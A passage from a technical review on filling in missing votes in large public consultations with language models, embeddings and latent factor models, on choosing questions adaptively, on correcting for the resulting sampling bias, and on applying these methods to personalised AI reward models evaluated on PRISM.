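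### Asking the language model directly

A simpler design uses no latent factors and no training. Lequeu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, the statements a participant had supported and opposed, and asked whether that person would approve of another statement. The answer had to be 1 or 0, and they used whichever answer the model gave a higher probability.

This takes one call to the language model for every empty cell. Lequeu and colleagues estimate that Eurhope would take about 250 million calls, so they tried the method only on three smaller consultations. At a hundred calls a second, Eurhope would take about a month. STUMP calls the language model only 4,366 times, once for each statement, and does the rest by multiplication. Asking about several statements in one prompt would take fewer calls, but Kim and Lee cite research showing that the order and labelling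 of options can change a language model's answers to survey questions.

Kim and Lee compared their own model with prompted ones on answers from 2018. The best prompt gave GPT-4o a respondent's demographic details and their answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target question. GPT-4o predicted 70.3% of missing answers correctly, compared with 78.7% for the trained model. The trained model also did better on missing years, with 72.3%. On unasked questions, GPT-4o did slightly better, with 70.3% compared with 67.2%. It makes sense that GPT-4o's score was the same for missing answers and unasked questions, because it doesn't learn from other respondents' answers to the target question and so loses nothing when there are none. But 70.3% probably overstates how well prompting would work on unasked questions, because finding the ten most correlated questions normally requires answers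 to the target question, which an organiser wouldn't have. Newer models may well do better, though, as GPT-4o dates from 2024.

A prompt that contains only one person's votes leaves out the information in everyone else's. Given only David's vote for more night trains, a language model must rely on general knowledge to predict whether he would also tax flying. A latent factor model can learn from everyone's votes whether the two opinions are correlated. Kim and Lee also point to studies in which prompted models reproduced the typical opinion of a demographic group and made its members look more alike than they are.

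Prompting has one clear advantage over a fixed embedding. The language model processes the past votes and the new statement together, so it can detect when one contradicts the other.

### Similar words and opposite opinions

Developers mostly train and test embedding models on tasks such as search, which reward placing texts on the same topic close together. Two opposing statements about abortion may therefore have similar embeddings. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) examined whether closeness between embeddings reflects agreement. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1.

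In the main example, a participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. One rewrite reverses the opinion by changing only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". Another keeps the opinion but rewords it, saying that true freedom requires legislation without religious influence. Sentence-T5-XL, an embedding model with 1.2 billion parameters, scored the original as more similar to the opposite opinion (0.87) than to the matching one (0.82).

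Blair and colleagues explain such errors by splitting each embedding into two parts. They assume that a few directions, which they call S, carry the opinion, and that the remaining directions, T, carry wording, style and anything else irrelevant to it. Let a be a text by the participant, p a statement that the participant prefers and n one that they like less. The difference in cosine similarity is then

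s(a, p) − s(a, n) = aₛ · (pₛ − nₛ) + aₜ · (pₜ − nₜ)

where the subscripts mark the two parts of each embedding. The first term measures how much closer p is to the participant in opinion, and the second how much closer it is in wording. Cosine similarity gives both terms the same weight. In the example, the total is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05, so the difference in wording outweighed whatever the opinion contributed.

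This problem is hard to see in ordinary data because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary. Blair and colleagues collected 11 data sets, covering 1,462 participants, from Polis, Remesh and surveys in which participants rated AI-written statements. On Polis and Remesh, people approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own texts about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. The main test used triplets of a participant's own text, a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower. Sentence-T5-XL placed the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text in 65.2% of cases, and BGE-large, another widely used embedding model, did so in 59.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

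To test wording against opinion, Blair and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite texts by real participants into 875 "hard triplets", each with one version that reverses the opinion in similar words and one that keeps it in different words. Sentence-T5-XL fell to 48.3% and BGE-large to 6.3%. They conclude that the apparent preference signal in ordinary data comes almost entirely from wording that happens to go along with opinion, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The 6.3% score shows that wording outweighs opinion when the two conflict as sharply as possible, but not how much each contributed to the 59.2%. The opinion term could be useful in ordinary cases and still be too small to outweigh the similarity of a near-copy. Their own later results show that Sentence-T5-XL's embeddings contain a good deal of information about opinions.

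### Training on hard triplets

One of their two remedies retrains the embedding model on artificial triplets of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote opinions from across the spectrum on 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote them in both ways. The embedding model was trained to place the matching opinion closer. For Sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor were enough.

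Blair and colleagues prove that this pushes the model in the right direction. They give the wording term a weight λ, where λ = 1 is ordinary cosine similarity. If the wording favours the wrong statement on average across a set of triplets, then the expected error on those triplets is lower for any 0 ≤ λ < 1 than at λ = 1. The proof relies on the error being a convex function of λ that is already rising at λ = 0. The error is therefore smallest at some negative λ, where the model would treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement, so they stopped training early.

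| Embedding model | Real preferences, before | Real preferences, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The top two models improved greatly on hard triplets, but the test triplets came from the same rewriting prompt as the training triplets, so the models had trained on very similar material. The gain on real preferences is a better guide, and it is small. Hard triplets account for only part of it, since training Sentence-T5-XL on ordinary triplets, in which similar opinions have similar wording, achieved about half of the total gain, raising accuracy on real preferences to 67.0%. When Blair and colleagues counted each participant equally, hard triplets improved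 accuracy by an average of two percentage points. Accuracy rose for 52% of participants and fell for 31%.

GPT-4o classified 913 of the remaining errors. It attributed 61% to surface similarity and about a fifth to participants' own texts, which revealed too little about their views. Many of the latter came from short Polis comments, and a better embedding model can't fix those errors.

### Learning the projection from votes

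The other remedy leaves the embedding model alone and learns a separate projection for each topic from its votes. Blair and colleagues multiply every embedding by a table L that reduces it to 20 numbers, and predict that people prefer statements whose projected embeddings are closer to those of their own texts:

score = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

Here x is the embedding of the statement. This is the distance model from political science, except that a person's position comes from what they wrote rather than how they voted.

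With the original Sentence-T5-XL embeddings, the projection reached 77.6% accuracy on real preferences and 81.1% on hard triplets, although it was trained without any hard triplets. In the example about religion and politics, the similarity of the opposite opinion fell from 0.87 to −0.74, while the similarity of the matching opinion rose to 0.99. The embeddings evidently already contained the information about opinions, but plain cosine similarity obscured it. Accuracy increased with the number of dimensions and levelled off at 20. A more flexible, nonlinear projection did worse, with 73.5% on real preferences and 66.5% on hard triplets.

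On average across topics, the projection overtook the retrained model on real preferences with about 50 labelled triplets, and accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000. A participant who wrote one text, agreed with five statements and rejected five would supply 25 triplets, so two such people could supply 50, though 50 triplets from different people would presumably be more informative.

The 77.6% result has some limitations. Blair and colleagues split the data by participant, so the test participants were not in the training data, but the same statements could appear in both parts. One of the surveys had only five statements. In that survey, a projection can do well partly by learning which statements are generally popular, which doesn't help it predict answers to a new statement. Four of the Polis conversations had only four to six test participants each, yet each conversation counts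 as much in the average as a survey with 90.

Participants' ratings of survey statements, on a scale from 0 to 6, provided another check. In one of the two abortion surveys, the rank correlation between similarity and rating was 0.42 with the original embeddings, 0.54 after retraining and 0.72 with the projection. In a survey about personalised chatbots, the correlations were 0.25, 0.39 and 0.33, so retraining worked better there than a projection learned from the survey's own votes.

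### What this implies for STUMP's projection

STUMP makes predictions using W, a linear projection learned from votes, like L, and never compares raw embeddings directly. W can give little weight to directions that carry only wording, so the poor results for cosine similarity are not direct evidence against STUMP. The success of L on frozen embeddings is encouraging because it suggests that a linear projection is enough to extract opinions and that more complicated methods may not help.

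Until there are enough votes, however, W has the same weakness as cosine similarity. In the formula for a training step, a vote's effect on predicted support for another statement is proportional to eⱼ · eₘ. This product is 0.87 for the legal and illegal versions in the example, so a vote for one raises the same person's predicted support for the other almost as much. Training can fit W to the direction in which the two differ only when people vote differently on them, or on similar pairs of other statements. The figure of 50 triplets can't be assumed to hold for STUMP, because Blair and colleagues took people's positions from their texts, whereas STUMP has to estimate uᵢ from votes at the same time as W.

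The form of the score matters too. As with ideal points, the distance formula amounts to an inner product plus an intercept-like number for each statement, −‖Lᵀx‖². Blair and colleagues suggest that this number may reflect the statement's general quality. A version without it, which leaves only an inner product as in STUMP, did just as well on real preferences (77.9%) but reached only 73.3% on hard triplets. STUMP can partly make up for the missing term if one of its factors has a similar value for everybody, but its formula doesn't ensure that.

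Transfer to new topics looks less certain than the 2022 abstract suggests. The retrained model, which used no votes on the topic, was nine points less accurate on real preferences than the projections learned from such votes. Blair and colleagues infer that preferences have a component shared across topics and another that only votes on the topic can reveal. A W taken from an earlier consultation would lack the second component until new votes came in. STUMP's context-specific projection might supply some of it, but Lequeu and colleagues had to remove that projection from their version.

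The two remedies can be combined. When Blair and colleagues learned a projection on top of the retrained embeddings, accuracy on real preferences barely changed, from 77.6% to 78.0%, but accuracy on hard triplets rose from 81.1% to 87.4%. STUMP can use retrained embeddings in the same way, and Lequeu and colleagues tested them as an alternative to LaBSE. Retrained embeddings are most likely to help when a new statement copies an older one but reverses its meaning, and W has been trained on too few votes to distinguish the two.

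## Choosing what to ask and whom to ask

The models described so far take the votes as given, but organisers also have to decide how many answers to ask each person for, which statements to ask about, and whether to ask everybody. Konya and colleagues claimed in 2022 that with STUMP, data efficiency increases in proportion to n, the total number of answers collected. In the workshop version of their abstract, they wrote that it "grows boundlessly".

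### Constant effort per person

The claim follows from their report that the number of answers per person can stay constant. Suppose that number is 15, about where accuracy levelled off in the dialogue that Bilich and colleagues tested. With 1,000 people and 1,000 statements, n is 15,000 and the table has a million cells, so data efficiency is about 67. With 10,000 of each, n is 150,000, the table has 100 million cells, and data efficiency is about 667. In general, if N = K and each person gives q answers, then n = qN and

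NK / n = N / q = n / q²

so ten times as many answers give ten times the data efficiency.

This only works if the number of statements grows with the number of people. If 10,000 people vote on the same 1,000 statements, n rises tenfold and data efficiency stays at 67.

The harder condition is that 15 answers remain enough as people and statements increase. The number of unknowns per person depends mainly on the rank, so a constant q is plausible only if the rank stays fixed. On Remesh, everyone replies to the same question, so later replies probably resemble earlier ones and the rank may well stop growing. Eurhope, by contrast, accepted proposals on any subject. Fifteen votes on trains and air travel are weak evidence of someone's views on mental health care, so a model that covers both may need another dimension.

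Suppose a person has to give three answers for each factor, so 15 answers are enough at rank 5. The table shows how new dimensions affect the claim when K grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

| How the rank grows | Rank at K = 10,000 | Answers per person | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 15 | 667 |
| With the square root of K | about 16 | about 47 | about 211 |
| In proportion to K | 50 | 150 | 67 |

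In the last row, the large consultation is no more efficient than the small one. In the middle row, efficiency roughly triples, but this takes 32 times as many answers if N also grows tenfold.

The wording of statements doesn't solve this problem. An embedding can show that a proposal is about mental health, but not where each participant stands on an issue that nobody has voted on. A model with its rank fixed at 5 would still predict those missing votes, and if the new topic made up a small part of the table, average accuracy would barely reflect how poor the predictions were. Konya and colleagues showed that effort per person stays constant for two particular procedures for collecting answers, but it might not stay constant in a consultation that keeps attracting new topics.

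### Are five answers enough?

According to Lequeu and colleagues, the 2022 paper found no gain in accuracy beyond five answers per person. If that were generally true, participants could stop voting after less than a minute. Lequeu and colleagues reexamined this in 2026 by limiting the models to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of each participant's votes. They used the three consultations for which they had demographic data: Remesh dialogues on the right to assemble and on campus protests, with about 300 people each, and a German consultation on taxation with 1,050.

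Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of agreements and the share of disagreements that a model predicts correctly. As the models received more votes, balanced accuracy kept improving, both overall and for the demographic group with the worst predictions, and the errors in each group's approval rates shrank.

These results don't have to contradict the earlier one. Suppose 80 of 100 hidden votes are agreements. A model that always predicts "agree" has an accuracy of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Suppose that after more votes it correctly predicts 12 of the 20 disagreements but gets 12 of the 80 agreements wrong. The extra votes have helped it predict who disagrees, but its accuracy is still 80%. Its balanced accuracy has risen to 72.5%, the average of 85% for agreements and 60% for disagreements. The measure may not be the only reason for the difference, though, since the 2026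 tests also covered other models and used a simplified STUMP.

Three other measures barely changed with more votes: the share of statements for which the predicted approval rate was statistically plausible, how equal the error rates were across demographic groups, and whether clusters of like-minded voters remained after the model completed the table. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that several weaknesses of current models are structural rather than a result of too few votes.

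That may be right, but their data can only show it for small numbers of votes. They set aside 30% of the votes for validation and testing, which left the average participant with roughly 17, 14 and 11 votes in the three consultations. "All votes" was therefore not very different from 16, and the experiment can't show what would happen with 50. It also doesn't test the scaling claim, because the numbers of people and statements stayed the same.

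### The most informative question

Fifteen well-chosen answers should be more informative than fifteen random ones. If Ana has already opposed three versions of a European army, her vote on a fourth adds little information. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to ordinary questionnaires in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*. For each respondent, their software picks the questions that should most reduce the variance of its predictions, and fills in the remaining answers by matrix factorization. In simulations on real surveys and in an experiment on Facebook, it used questions more efficiently than simpler methods did. The size of the improvement depended on which underlying attitudes a question measured.

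More recent methods measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes/no answer with probability p of a yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. Choosing a question then takes four steps:

1. Predict the person's answers to the target questions, which are the ones the organiser ultimately wants to know about, and add up their entropies.
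2. For each candidate question, predict how likely each possible reply is.
3. Pretend that the person has given each reply in turn, and recalculate the predictions and the entropy for the targets.
4. Average the results, weighting each by the probability of that reply, and ask the question with the lowest average.

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy from the first step minus the average from the last.

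In the invented table, David's only vote is in favor of more night trains. Suppose we want to predict his view of a tax on air travel, and the model gives him a 50% chance of supporting it, which is an entropy of 1 bit. We could ask him about either a European army or scrapping every tax on fuel.

| Candidate question | David's reply | Chance of this reply | Chance he supports the air travel tax after it | Remaining entropy |
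|---|---|---|---|---|
| European army | agree | 50% | 20% | 0.72 |
| European army | disagree | 50% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Scrap every tax on fuel | agree | 10% | 5% | 0.29 |
| Scrap every tax on fuel | disagree | 90% | 55% | 0.99 |

Asking about the army leaves 0.72 bits on average, a gain of 0.28. Asking about fuel leaves 0.1 × 0.29 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.92 bits, a gain of only 0.08. If David wanted to scrap fuel taxes, the organiser could be nearly sure of his opinion on flying, but he probably doesn't, and the organiser would learn almost nothing from his "disagree". So the software should ask about the army, even if the question seems odd to David. A question that divides people evenly can also be useless. If opinions on changing the clocks are unrelated to opinions on flying, the entropy stays at 1 bit whatever he replies.

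Every number in the table comes from the model, so if supporters of an army don't in fact tend to oppose the tax, the software will choose the wrong question and draw the wrong conclusion from the reply.

### Training a language model to choose questions

For this to work, the model's predictions have to change in the right way after each reply. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long sequences of questions and answers from many people. Each sequence contained one person's answers, with the questions in shuffled order, and the model was trained to predict each answer from the ones before it. The model has no explicit latent factors. What it learns about a person shows up only in its predictions of that person's further answers, but those predictions are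 enough to calculate expected information gain.

One of their tests used OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice political questions with answers from American survey respondents. In each trial, the software interviewed a person who was not in the training data. It could choose from 20 questions and then predicted the person's answers to five others, the target questions. After four answers, 59.9% of its predictions were correct, compared with 40.9% for the original Llama model with randomly chosen questions. A version with a different kind of fine-tuning, which asked the questions whose embeddings were closest to those of the targets, got 50.2% correct.

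These comparisons change both the model and the method of choosing questions, so they don't show how much the choice of questions contributes. Another test suggests that it contributes little on average. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of available questions from 10 to 25, accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 60.7%. Selection matters much more for unusual opinions. When the person's actual answer to a target question was one that fewer than 30% of people give, the relative improvement over random questions was five times as large as it was across all target questions. A latent factor model is also most likely to miss unusual opinions, so a modest average gain could still be useful.

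A poor model can make careful selection worse than none. In another test, based on the game Twenty Questions, the software had to identify a hidden object. With the original Llama model, choosing questions by expected information gain reduced accuracy on the hardest targets by almost 15% compared with random questions. With the fine-tuned model, it improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. Let p be the model's distribution of answers, q the true one, Z the target answers and X* the questions that look best according to the model. Then

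E_q[log p(Z | X*)] ≥ E_p[log p(Z | X*)] − √( E_p[log² p(Z | X*)] · χ²(q ‖ p) )

The left side measures how well the model predicts real people's answers, and the first term on the right is the model's own estimate of this. The χ² term measures the mismatch between p and q. When it is large, an interview that does very well in simulation can still lead to poor predictions of real people's answers.

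Picking one question at a time can also miss combinations that are informative only together. If each further answer adds less information than it would have added earlier, a theorem guarantees that this greedy method obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected information gain of the best possible set. Wang and colleagues also simulated several questions ahead, which did better than the greedy method on all three of their data sets.

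Open consultations present two further difficulties. Wang and colleagues split their data by person, so the model had already seen other people answer the same questions, whereas a newly submitted statement has no earlier answers. Choosing questions also requires a lot of computation. Choosing one question for one person would take 38 million predictions if all 4,366 Eurhope statements were both candidates and targets. Using 20 candidates and five targets reduces this to 200, but someone has to choose those 25 statements.

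### Choosing people as well

Wang and colleagues interview one person at a time and learn about that person. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, consider a budget too small to interview everyone. In each round, their software picks one question, puts it to a fraction of the population, and predicts how everyone else would have answered.

A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B picks the question by expected information gain, added up over the whole population. A graph neural network does the rest. It represents the survey as a network of three kinds of points: people, demographic attributes such as "age 18–29", and possible answers to each question. Links connect people to their attributes and to the answers they have given. Each point has a list of numbers, which the software updates by mixing in the lists of the points linked to it, so people with similar backgrounds and answers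 end up with similar lists. If hᵥ is person v's list and h_c the list for answer c, the predicted probability of that answer is

exp(hᵥ · h_c / τ) / Σ exp(hᵥ · h_c′ / τ)

where the sum covers all the options for the question and τ is a learned constant. This is the familiar inner product of a person's numbers and an answer's numbers. But here the software computes a person's numbers from their links, so demographic attributes allow it to make predictions even for someone who hasn't answered anything.

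To choose respondents when it can interview k people, the software sorts people into k clusters and asks the person at the centre of each. It then adds their answers to the network, predicts everyone else's answers, and treats those predictions as real answers when it chooses the next question.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three American data sets. They took 3,326 respondents and 30 yes/no policy questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), and 2,368 respondents and 30 questions with three to five options each from OpinionQA. They also took 40 questions from Twin-2K, mostly on economic preferences and decision-making. They report 2,368 respondents for Twin-2K too, but elsewhere describe it as a survey of 2,000 people, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. They trained the models on people from the South and tested them on people from the West, using 20 candidate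 questions and five target questions.

The method did better than three simpler ones on every data set and at every budget. On CES, when it could ask 10% of people in each round, its accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than the best alternative's after one round and 12.6% higher (roughly nine percentage points) after four. The accuracies after four rounds for different numbers of respondents help to show where the gain comes from.

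| People asked in each round | CES | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 78.4% | 48.0% |
| 30%, chosen by the software | 79.0% | 48.4% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 79.3% | 49.0% |
| 50%, chosen by the software | 80.1% | 49.6% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 50.7% |

With no answers from the West, the network predicts 76% of the CES answers correctly, using demographic attributes and patterns it learned in the South. Asking everybody four questions adds less than five points. The best alternative at the 10% budget must have scored about 70%, which is lower than the network's score without asking anyone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from filling in answers with the network, since choosing the right people adds less than one point in every row. Ding and colleagues' comparisons also show larger gains from the network's predictions than from the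 choice of questions.

On OpinionQA, the software predicts only about half of the target answers correctly, even after everyone has answered four questions. This is well above chance for questions with three to five options, but it would be an unreliable basis for attributing a view to any particular person.

One of the simpler methods filled in the missing answers with the language model's predictions and treated them as real. It didn't consistently beat leaving the answers blank, and its probabilities often became less reliable with each round, particularly at small budgets. This is unsurprising, because a language model's prediction of Ben's answer from Ben's own record contains no new information about him. Adding it to his record only makes the model more confident in what it had already guessed. The network's predictions do add new information, because they also use other people's answers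 to the question.

Choosing respondents carefully matters more for people whose answers are hard to predict. Ding and colleagues ranked people by how much the predictions for them improved when the software could see their real answers. For the top 5% on CES, accuracy was 42.0% when nobody answered, 72.0% when a random half did, and 82.6% when the software chose the half. Someone unlike everyone else tends to form a cluster of their own, which may be why the software asks them more often. Some of the improvement from asking these people is built in, because they were selected for how much asking them helps, but this doesn't explain the 10.6-point difference between random selection and the software's selection.

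Planning several steps ahead, which had helped Wang and colleagues, made no useful difference here. At a 10% budget, accuracy was 48.5% with planning and 48.8% without. Ding and colleagues ran only three simulations per candidate question, which may be too few. They prove that, if additional answers bring diminishing returns, choosing the best question and respondents together in each round gathers at least 43% of the information that a perfect plan would. Their software chooses the question first and then uses cluster centres to pick respondents, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

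Four rounds at 10% amount to 0.4 answers per person. For 25 questions, this gives a data efficiency of 62.5, not counting the thousands of answers from the South that made it possible. The test was also easier than a real survey. Ding and colleagues had removed respondents with missing answers, so everyone the software picked was certain to reply.

### Questions that cannot reveal a split

Organisers choose the form of a question as well as its subject. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of the most common forms, a choice between two options, can hide a deep division. Suppose people rank railways, research and defence as priorities for a budget. In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In another, half rank railways first, research second and defence last, and the other half rank them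 in the opposite order. In both populations, every choice between two options splits 50–50.

Asking people for their favourite among all three options distinguishes the two populations. In the mixed population, each option gets a third of the answers, while in the divided one nobody picks research. Larger sets are more tiring to compare, so Ouaguenouni and colleagues examine the trade-off between each person's effort and the number of people needed.

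This problem arises when answers are kept only as totals. If the software keeps each person's answers together, two choices per person are enough to tell the two populations apart in this example. In the divided population, everyone who prefers railways to research also prefers research to defence, compared with a third of such people in the mixed one. Latent factor models use individual records in this way, so the problem affects them less than it affects a published list of pairwise results. An organiser who only wants to know the winner may not need to detect such a split. Shah and Yu show in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* that the number of answers required then depends on the aggregation rule.

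### When the votes are no longer a random sample

Adaptive questioning collects answers where the model is uncertain, so the people who vote on a statement are no longer representative of all participants. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a consultation that includes a statement supporting a European army. Half are likely supporters, and 90% of them would agree with the statement. The other half are hard to predict, and 50% of them would agree, so true approval is 70%. The software asks 40% of the unpredictable people (200), of whom 100 agree, and 10% of the likely supporters (50), of whom 45 agree. Approval among those who voted is 145/250, or 58%.

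The usual correction divides each vote by the probability that the software would ask for it. The 100 agreements then count as 100/0.4 = 250 and the 45 as 45/0.1 = 450, for a total of 700 out of 1,000, the correct 70%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction works because the bias in the software's selection is known exactly. The weighted sample is still not equivalent to a random one, because each likely supporter's vote in this example counts for ten people, so a few unusual replies from that group could shift the result a good deal.

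The correction also requires random selection. If the software always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, or always picks the person at the centre of a cluster, the alternatives have no chance of being selected, and no weight can make up for people who could never have been asked. The greedy methods of Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both have this problem. A better design would make informative questions more likely without making them certain, and record the probabilities. *Active Testing* (2021), a paper on measuring a model's accuracy from few labelled examples, shows that this kind of random selection, with suitable weights, can give unbiased estimates that are more precise than those from a plain random sample. Polis already orders statements partly at random, so its answers could be weighted if the software stored the probabilities.

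Weighting does not always improve the trained model. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias from active selection harms simple models such as linear regression but can help large neural networks, which have so many parameters that they easily fit noise. The bias could harm or help latent factor models, since some consultations have several votes per unknown and others have fewer votes than unknowns. An organiser could train on unweighted votes and use weights only to estimate approval rates.

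In adaptive interviews, people also get the questions in different orders, which may affect their answers. Someone who has just voted on three proposals about climate change may view a tax on air travel differently from someone who has just voted on the cost of living. Wang and colleagues assume that earlier questions don't affect later answers. Zhang and colleagues found that they could improve their predictions by accounting for order effects, so the assumption is probably not quite true.

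Letting participants choose doesn't produce a random sample either. When people can vote as often as they like, some groups cast far more votes than others and distort the totals (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024).

A simple safeguard is to choose some questions at random. If every Eurhope participant had answered three random questions in addition to any others, the organisers would have had about 163,000 random votes. That would have been plenty to measure the model's accuracy on votes it had no part in choosing, both overall and in all but the smallest countries. It would have been only 37 votes per statement, enough to estimate each approval rate to within about 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise for most purposes.

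## Applying the method to AI reward models

Chatbot developers face a larger version of the problem Eurhope's organisers had. Every new prompt adds responses that nobody has judged, and an ordinary reward model ignores the differences between users. *LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) predicts a separate score for each user by combining text embeddings with a latent factor model, as STUMP does for statements.

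### From statements to responses

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. A pretrained reward model, which stays frozen, turns the two together into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers in the tests by Bose and colleagues. User u's reward for the response is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Each of the K columns of the table V is a reward direction, a way of scoring any response from its embedding. The K numbers in w_u are user u's weights on these scores. V serves the same purpose as STUMP's projection W. An ordinary reward model is the special case in which everyone has the same weights.

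Users choose between responses instead of agreeing or disagreeing. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that u prefers y₁ to y₂ as

σ(r_u(x, y₁) − r_u(x, y₂))

Bilich and colleagues used the same expression for choices between two Remesh replies.

The first stage of training fits V and the weights of many users together by maximum likelihood. The second stage keeps V fixed and uses a new user's choices to fit only that user's weights. With K = 8, V contains 32,768 numbers, but each new user adds only eight. LoRe also requires a user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1.

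Suppose there are two reward directions, one for detail and one for warmth. Response A is thorough but cool, and scores 2 for detail and 0.5 for warmth. Response B is short and kind, and scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth.

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 62% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
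| Carla | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 27% |

Ana ranks A first, Carla ranks B first, and Ben is indifferent. A single reward model trained on many choices by all three would predict about a 46% chance of choosing A for each of them, which is close to the actual chance only for Ben.

LoRe's rule about weights means that a response scoring 2.5 for both detail and warmth would beat A and B for every possible user, including someone who hates long answers. To represent that person, LoRe needs another column of V that rewards brevity.

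### What the variants change

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights, so one direction can serve both people who like detail and people who dislike it. Their method, PReF, also chooses the questions for each new user by generating pairs of responses for which its prediction of the user's preference is least certain. In a test with simulated users, 15 answers to such questions were as useful as more than 40 answers to random ones.

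*PAL* (2024) replaces the inner product with a distance. Each user has an ideal point, which is a weighted mixture of a few prototype points shared by everyone. Responses closer to the user's ideal point receive a higher reward. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a user can want something different from a recipe than from an answer about religion. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

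A few choices can't determine a user's weights exactly. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, therefore represent each user by a probability distribution, which narrows as the user makes more choices. The software compares this distribution with K shared ones to obtain the weights, and then moves its predictions towards 50%:

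σ(μ / √(1 + πs² / 8))

μ is the weighted average of the differences between the two responses on each direction, and s² is the weighted variance of those differences. For Ana, μ is 0.5 and s² is 1, so her predicted chance of choosing A falls from 62% to 60%. The correction measures how much the difference between the responses varies across directions. Ana's lack of data affects it only through her weights, so it would be the same if she had made a thousand choices and those weights were known exactly. The probabilities still become more reliable. On PRISM, a data set described below, predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single reward model.

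Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the weights into a shared part and a personal one:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

In the example, w̄ would be about (0.53, 0.47), and Ana's δ_u about (0.27, −0.27). The weights can be negative. Training penalises large personal terms. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, and comparing it with the full model shows how much the personal terms contribute. The individual columns of V have no fixed meaning, as in any latent factor model, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the shared direction Vw̄ and each user's overall direction V(w̄ + δ_u).

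### Two collections of human choices

Most tests with real people use PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced to study disagreements over values and controversial subjects. Its participants talked to 21 language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the larger Community Alignment data set, which they present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

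| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Form of answer | rating from 1 to 100 | best of four responses |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

How much an answer reveals depends on its form. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that PRISM's ratings show how strongly a person prefers one response to another, while choosing the best of four responses doesn't reveal how the person would rank the other three.

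Because no two PRISM participants share a prompt, each column of the table contains only one person's answers. Matrix factorization without text could not use one participant's answers to help predict another's, so any common pattern has to come from the embeddings. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several judgements of the same responses, so they had language models simulate users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. Their good results on PRISM therefore mostly show how well PReF predicts simulated people.

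### Accuracy for seen and new users

The next table gives the percentage of PRISM choices each method predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%. "Seen" users contributed to the first stage of training, and "new" users contributed only to the second. VPL, another personalised method, computes a code for each user from their earlier choices. VRF is the method of Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Bose and colleagues, seen | Bose and colleagues, new | Lee and colleagues, seen | Lee and colleagues, new |
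|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| One trained model for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| VRF | – | – | 62.1 | 61.6 |

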